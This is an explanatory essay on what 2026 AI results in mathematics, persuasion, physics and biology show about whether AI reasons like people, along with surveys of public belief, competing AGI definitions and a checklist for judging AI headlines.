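Mathematicians can learn more about an AI system's abilities from the ideas in a proof than from the fact that the proof is correct. The first famous AI result of 2026 came in May and used familiar ideas. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if you place a given number of points on a flat surface. With five points, the most is seven pairs. Erdős believed that for large numbers of points, no arrangement could do much better than a suitably spaced grid, but OpenAI's model found arrangements that did.

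Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* concluded that the model had cleverly combined ideas from several fields without inventing a new technique. Most people who worked on the problem had believed Erdős was right and tried to prove it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who reviewed the model's output, thought that it succeeded by persisting with approaches people might have dismissed and by drawing on a vast range of techniques. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes an email from the computer scientist Cal Newport that includes Bloom's assessment. Newport compared such models to the design software that helped architects plan more daring buildings but was not a better architect itself.

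That comparison fits the May result better than later ones. Design software does not normally outpace the architect, as Alpöge says Claude did.

Some of the later proofs also contain ideas that specialists consider new. The Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI's model proved in October, is about systems of equations such as *x* − *y* = 3, in which the numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. According to the conjecture, even when some solution satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1 percent is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009 and is married to Aaronson, studied the proof closely with other experts. Earlier attempts had failed to get past the limitations of two codes, which are ways of writing information with built-in redundancy.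 The model constructed a new code that avoids those limitations. The new code starts from one of the two older ones, and Moshkovitz calls it "Hadamard with a noise test".

It is too early to say whether AI has surpassed human thinking on the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that the proof of the weaker version used many things people had already toyed with, while the full proof seemed at first glance to have completely different ingredients. His colleague James Maynard said nobody could yet tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques.

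Mathematicians also value theories, which are harder to recognize than proofs. No calculator could have subtracted three from two before anyone had the concept of negative numbers. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in August that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics. The newer proofs may change that judgment once people understand them. The mathematician Terence Tao was unimpressed by what people had learned so far. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as comparing the process to strip-mining, which takes the fruits and leaves the landscape barren.

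### Beating a measured group

Unlike open problems, tests provide human scores to compare with an AI system's, but a higher AI score can mean less than it seems. In 2021, OpenAI gave the same set of simple math problems to an early model and to children aged 9 to 12. The children scored 60 percent and the model 55. Two years later, the company's best model solved those problems easily and scored 700 out of 800 on the math section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam. Yet Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* notes that AI tools of that time were notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry", a task most of the children could presumably have done correctly.

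The comparison is more impressive when the people are experts. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A donation is better evidence of persuasion than a survey answer because it costs the giver money.

But a ratio does not show how persuasive either side was. Three times as many donors as canvassers got could mean 6 people in 100 instead of 2, or 60 instead of 20. An AI system could also persuade more people than a human does without understanding them better, for example by having more facts at hand or by answering every objection without getting impatient.

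### Doing the whole job

A job is more than a series of set tasks. Suppose a person needs 10 hours to write a report. An AI system drafts it in five minutes, but someone then spends four hours checking and correcting the draft. The system saves six hours of work, but the employer still needs someone who understands the subject well enough to find the mistakes.

Mathematics is a useful case because AI has already taken over much of one central task, proving theorems. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in July. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" very soon at what professional mathematicians do. Many of the others were optimistic about their own work. Even some who thought AI might eventually outdo them at everything argued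 that solving open problems is only one purpose of mathematics.

*Slopocalypse*, a critical blog post about the October release, makes a similar point about incentives. Mathematicians earn credit for solving famous problems because that usually requires new understanding. When a model solves hundreds of them in papers that few people can follow, solving a problem no longer implies new understanding.

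The release also created work for people. Moshkovitz spent several weeks doing little but trying to understand one proof. The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), wrote that most of OpenAI's papers were long and extremely difficult to read, and that there were not enough experts to check and shorten them all.

This weakness may be temporary. In another post on the same site, an anonymous mathematician early in their career wrote that AI was already better than people at proving things and did a phenomenal job of explaining a proof step by step. Moshkovitz's group used GPT-6 Astra to help understand OpenAI's proof. The model that wrote the October papers had instructions to solve problems, and a model that can explain a proof when asked may still write a poor paper when its task is something else.

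The anonymous mathematician had solved enough open problems with GPT Pro to publish ten papers in a semester, and wanted to know how universities would now decide whom to promote. The post suggests hiring people for teaching, mentoring and working with colleagues. On that account, AI has replaced mathematicians in the task that used to determine their careers, but much of their job remains.

People also still choose most of the problems. The economist Joshua Gans, quoted by Zvi, said in October that AI had not yet been shown to be better at making conjectures or at final verification, though he expected that to change soon.

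In physics, even a perfect reasoner would also be limited by the need for experiments. Strassler points out that a model could invent seven theories of quantum gravity without being able to tell which one describes our universe. AI also has yet to produce a realistic theory of quantum gravity. Defector reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens in a failed attempt. AI has been more useful to physicists who bring it a well-defined problem. Matt Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, used Claude to solve new classes of integrals, and then to find other sciences in which the same integrals appear. He has since used the results in dozens of projects with experts in those fields.

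A model that does better on hard problems is not always more useful at work. In *AI #197*, Zvi concluded after trying GPT-6.2 Astra that it was more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most things. That is one person's experience, and none of these accounts comes from a controlled trial. They are good evidence that AI is changing researchers' daily work, but they do not establish that it could do the whole job without them.

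### Why the strengths are uneven

AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. Defector's *What Gets Left Out Of Math's New Era?* gives coding as the standard example, and mathematics is another.

Easy checking helps in two ways. The first is in training. Developers can have a model attempt a problem 100 times, find the 5 that reached the right answer, and adjust the model to make attempts like those more likely. They can repeat this with millions of problems without paying anyone to mark them. This is much harder with career advice, because it may take years to find out whether the advice was good, and people may disagree even then.

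Checking also helps when the model is in use. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 300 attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, about 95 percent. Lean can then identify any proof that works. Without a checker, the user would have to read through 300 plausible arguments to find the roughly three that are right.

This is also why a single discovery can be misleading about a model's general ability. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* objected to the excitement over the May result. OpenAI had probably tried its new model on many of Erdős's problems before finding one it could solve, and a mathematician then got an older public model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, to reproduce the result. To show that the new model was more capable, OpenAI would have had to give both models the same problems and number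 of attempts. The objection was reasonable in May, but it is weaker against the later results, which include many problems that had resisted far more human effort.

But easy checking cannot fully explain these results. Anyone can check how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, yet models still got such questions wrong too often. A checkable answer helps only if developers train the model on similar problems or run a check before it replies. AI also beat the experts at persuasion, even though no program can verify that an argument will change someone's mind. Models may have learned to persuade from the enormous amount of argument in their training text, or from training that rewarded replies people liked.

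Even specialists find the pattern hard to predict. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

### Do better results mean different reasoning?

AI getting better results than people is weak evidence about whether it reasons as they do. A model that tries 10,000 approaches to a problem in a week would prove more theorems than a mathematician who tries ten in a year, even if it worked through each approach exactly as the mathematician would. It could also prove more theorems by working in a way no mathematician would recognize.

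The proofs do not show whether AI reasoned as people do, because mathematicians have always left their false starts out of finished proofs, and a proof need not record how its author found it. Specialists can follow the new code in the Unique Games proof and say which obstacle it overcomes, so the model's result fits into human mathematics. But they cannot tell from the proof whether the model noticed the obstacle first and then looked for a way around it, as a person might have.

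Bloom's account of the May result is more informative because he had read the model's full output. He describes differences in patience and breadth of knowledge, and a person could have more of both without reasoning in a new way. The model also searched for a counterexample where most people had looked for a proof. That could reflect a difference in how it chooses what to try, or just that a mathematician loses months on a bad idea and a model loses a few minutes.

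Researchers could test whether a model defers to authority by giving it false conjectures it has not seen before and telling it, in half the cases, that leading experts believe them. If the model spent less time looking for counterexamples in those cases, it would be deferring much as Erdős's successors did.

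## Where does public belief about AI thinking go beyond the evidence?

Most people form their views of AI from the news and from using it themselves, and few read Lean proofs or benchmark papers. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65 percent of US adults in a May 2026 Elon University poll had used a language model in the past week, up from 52 percent in early 2025.

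### What surveys measure

The newest polls measure people's hopes and fears about AI more than whether they believe it thinks. In the Elon poll, 64 percent agreed that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks. Among users, 39 percent said they were growing overly dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, but people can depend on a tool, such as satellite navigation, without believing it thinks.

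People also have different things in mind when they hear "AI". When Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults in February what kind of AI they think of first, 29 percent named chatbots and 8 percent named robots or science fiction. Before 2026, Pew introduced a question about AI by describing AI as "designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", which invites a comparison with people.

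The Lion's *Poll* reports a June 2026 survey of 2,585 people on legal rights for AI. Among registered voters, 77 percent said AI should always be treated as a tool that humans control, and 11 percent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. These figures don't measure how many people think AI can feel. Someone could believe that a chatbot suffers and still oppose making it a legal person, and someone else could support legal personhood for AI without thinking it can feel, for the same practical reasons that companies have it.

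Older surveys asked about feeling more directly. In 2023, about one in five US adults told the Sentience Institute, a research organization, that some AI systems were already sentient. In a study published in 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had 300 Americans rate ChatGPT on a 100-point scale from "clearly not an experiencer" to "clearly an experiencer". Two-thirds gave a rating above the lowest point. This doesn't show that two-thirds of Americans think ChatGPT is conscious, because the group includes anyone who chose 2 out of 100.

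The public and AI researchers may have similar views on whether AI can have subjective experience. Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues asked both groups how likely it was that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2024. The median answer was 5 percent among the public and 1 percent among AI researchers. For 2034, the medians were 30 and 25 percent. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so the evidence does not support certainty either way.

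Beliefs about AI's abilities are easier to check, provided people say which ability they mean. In Elon University's early 2025 survey, about half of language model users thought the model was smarter than they were. They are probably right if they mean that it knows more facts, but it may still miscount the mugs in a photograph.

### Why people trust AI answers too much

In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People generally overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

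Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and people think, on average, that each answer has a 70 percent chance of being right. If longer explanations raise this to 80 percent for right and wrong answers alike, people become more overconfident and no better at spotting the mistakes. Steyvers and colleagues partly remedied this by changing the explanations to express doubt where the model's own probabilities were low, which brought people's confidence closer to the model's accuracy.

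In these experiments, people overrated models that are now old. If they were equally confident about a model that got 95 of the 100 questions right, they would be underrating it. But they would still have trouble finding its five mistakes, especially since models' reasoning is often coherent even when it is wrong.

The way an AI system presents its answers can also affect how accurate people think they are. Michelle Cohn and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 people use a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in both text and speech. People who heard the voice found the system more humanlike and rated its information as more accurate. The ratings also rose when the system called itself "I" instead of "the system", but in only one of the contexts the researchers tested.

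A humanlike style can also make people more careful. In another 2024 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. This suggests that the danger comes less from an AI using the word "I" than from it sounding confident even when its answer is doubtful.

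### Centaur in the news

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict people's choices in psychology experiments, and it does this well. But the NOMIS Foundation presented it under the title *AI that thinks like us*. The exaggeration began with the researchers rather than with journalists, since their own title described Centaur as able to "capture human cognition".

Some coverage of Liu and Ding's criticism went too far in the other direction. SciTechDaily said that Centaur may have memorized patterns in its training data. It described a test in which the researchers replaced the questions with "Please choose option A" and Centaur kept producing the "correct answers". But Centaur's task was to predict what a person had chosen, so an answer was "correct" if it matched that person's choice, even a bad one.

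In the actual test, Liu and Ding replaced only the instructions, so Centaur could still see the person's earlier choices. The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* describes this more accurately, and reports that without the original instructions, Centaur beat Llama, the model it was built from, on only two of the four tasks. The article still maintains that a model that understood the tasks should have fallen to chance without the instructions. But a psychologist who could see someone's last 50 choices would also do better than chance without them.

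Neither study went as far as the headlines, which gave the impression that scientists had built an AI that thinks like a human and that other scientists had then proved it doesn't.

### The CRISPR-like discovery

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had "autonomously discovered" a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave "only high-level direction". CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses that scientists now use to edit genes, includes a row of repeated DNA sequences. Claude found a similar-looking row next to the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

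*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which Claude agents spent 21.5 hours on a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent, reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme, wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic's scientists then found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme was active and did not know what the system does.

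The claims soon went beyond this. The preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), concludes that language models can "initiate biological discoveries". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on X that the company suspected the system "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after the announcement, according to *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN story carried by Scripps News. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026), published two days after the announcement, correctly explained that the system's function was unknown, but anyone who read only the headline would have thought that Claude had found a gene editor.

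Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then disputed that the system was new. He had come across the enzymes in 2022 and was a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that included them. His group called them "jumbotrons" and had identified the repeats more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, but had not published the work. He had also shared drafts about it with Claude. Mestre told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding".

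Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not prove that it had. He thought information about his research might have reached Claude through training, but found it more plausible that people had guided the search more than "autonomous discovery" suggests. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* went further and said the model could have got the information only from his private materials. But Anthropic had sent the agents to search public DNA databases, so they could have found the pattern there, as he had.

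The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story, reports Anthropic's reply that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to those transcripts. The first point is compatible with Mestre's account, since his work was unpublished. The other two points contradict his first explanation but not his second. Anthropic's scientists had given the agents five example enzymes and had not described their exact prompts.

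Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that his group had been talking with Mestre about these enzymes for years. Claude was therefore not the first to find the system, although it may have found it independently. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that AI using its own judgment about what was interesting in the data was a real shift. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin thought that AI was better at searching large amounts of data for something rare than at making imaginative breakthroughs, and pointed out that experts had directed the work.

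Publishing the prompts and full transcripts would show how much direction Claude received. Anthropic could also let outside biologists choose another family of enzymes and write the instructions. This would test whether Claude can make similar discoveries without Anthropic's experts steering it, though it would not settle who found the first system.

### Has general intelligence arrived?

Some people say AI has already reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said so and proposed moving on to the next milestone. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that current language models qualify by reasonable standards. They reasoned that AGI should not have to be perfect or an expert in everything, because no person is.

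Whether a system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on the definition. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale whose first level, "emerging AGI", requires a system to do at least as well as an unskilled person on a wide range of tasks. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) set a higher standard, matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divided cognition into ten abilities, such as mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and scored each out of 10. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, while the ARC Prize Foundation defines it by how efficiently a system learns.

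| Definition | What AGI must do | How AI has done |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, first level | Match an unskilled person on a wide range of tasks | ChatGPT qualified in 2023 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult on ten abilities | GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | No agreed test |
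| ARC Prize Foundation | Learn any skill a person can, as efficiently | GPT-6 Astra does not qualify, despite matching people on action efficiency |

ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 for paying users in 2023, so much the same system qualified as AGI at Google DeepMind's lowest level but was barely a quarter of the way to AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' standard. Both ratings can be right because they use different definitions of AGI.

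A total score can also hide a serious weakness. GPT-5 got all 10 points for mathematics but none for storing new long-term memories. A system with full marks on the other nine abilities and zero on memory storage would score 90 percent despite having a kind of amnesia. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can disguise this weakness by letting a model work with a very long text. The dispute over Astra's harness was also about how to treat a weak memory.

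People who deny that AGI has arrived can also overstate how well humans perform. Alberto contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with people, who he said "reliably score >90%". OpenAI estimated that the average tester scored about half that on the public games. Sol was still far behind, but by less than Alberto claimed.

"Superhuman" also needs a definition. On Google DeepMind's scale, the chess program Stockfish is superhuman because it beats everyone at chess, but a superintelligence would have to outperform everyone at a wide range of tasks. Producing one proof that nobody else could find would not be enough to make an AI system a superintelligence.

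### Denials that later results overtook

Confident statements about what AI cannot do have also often been wrong. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. By 2023, OpenAI's models could answer correctly when asked what happens to the object.

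LeCun may have been right that few texts state this fact about tables, but he wrongly assumed that a model could learn only what its training text stated outright.

Planning is another example. The computer scientist Kambhampati and his colleagues tested models on puzzles about stacking blocks, including a disguised version that replaced the usual words with misleading ones. No ordinary language model they tested in 2024 solved more than 5 percent of the disguised puzzles. Then OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and the group found that it solved 52.8 percent of them, although it did much worse on longer problems. The earlier measurements were sound, but anyone who concluded from them that AI could not plan would have been wrong within months.

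"The Illusion of Thinking," a paper from Apple, suggested that models face fundamental barriers to reasoning, and the ARC Prize Foundation predicted that people would stay more efficient at its games. Later results also went against both claims. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even harder to reconcile with the idea that models only repeat what they have read, because nobody had written a proof for it to repeat.

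These results refute the claim that AI cannot reason, if reasoning means working through steps to a correct answer that the system did not already have, but not the claim that AI reasons differently from people or makes mistakes few people would make. No proof or test score could refute the claim that a machine's reasoning is never "real" reasoning, however well it performs, and that claim cannot be used to predict what the machine will be able to do next year.

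### Questions to ask about a headline

- What did the researchers measure? "Thinks like a human" may mean that a model predicted which button someone pressed.
- Which model did they test, and when? A failure in 2024 is weak evidence about a model from late 2026.
- Who were the people in the comparison, and did they have the same information, time and tools?
- Could the system have succeeded without the ability in the headline, or failed despite having it? Look for an experiment that tested this.
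- If the system discovered something, who chose the problem, what help did it receive, and did anyone else already know the answer?
- If the headline announces general intelligence, whose definition does it use, and would the same system pass another one?
- If the headline says that AI "cannot" do something, is there a reason that would apply to future models, or did one model just fail a test?
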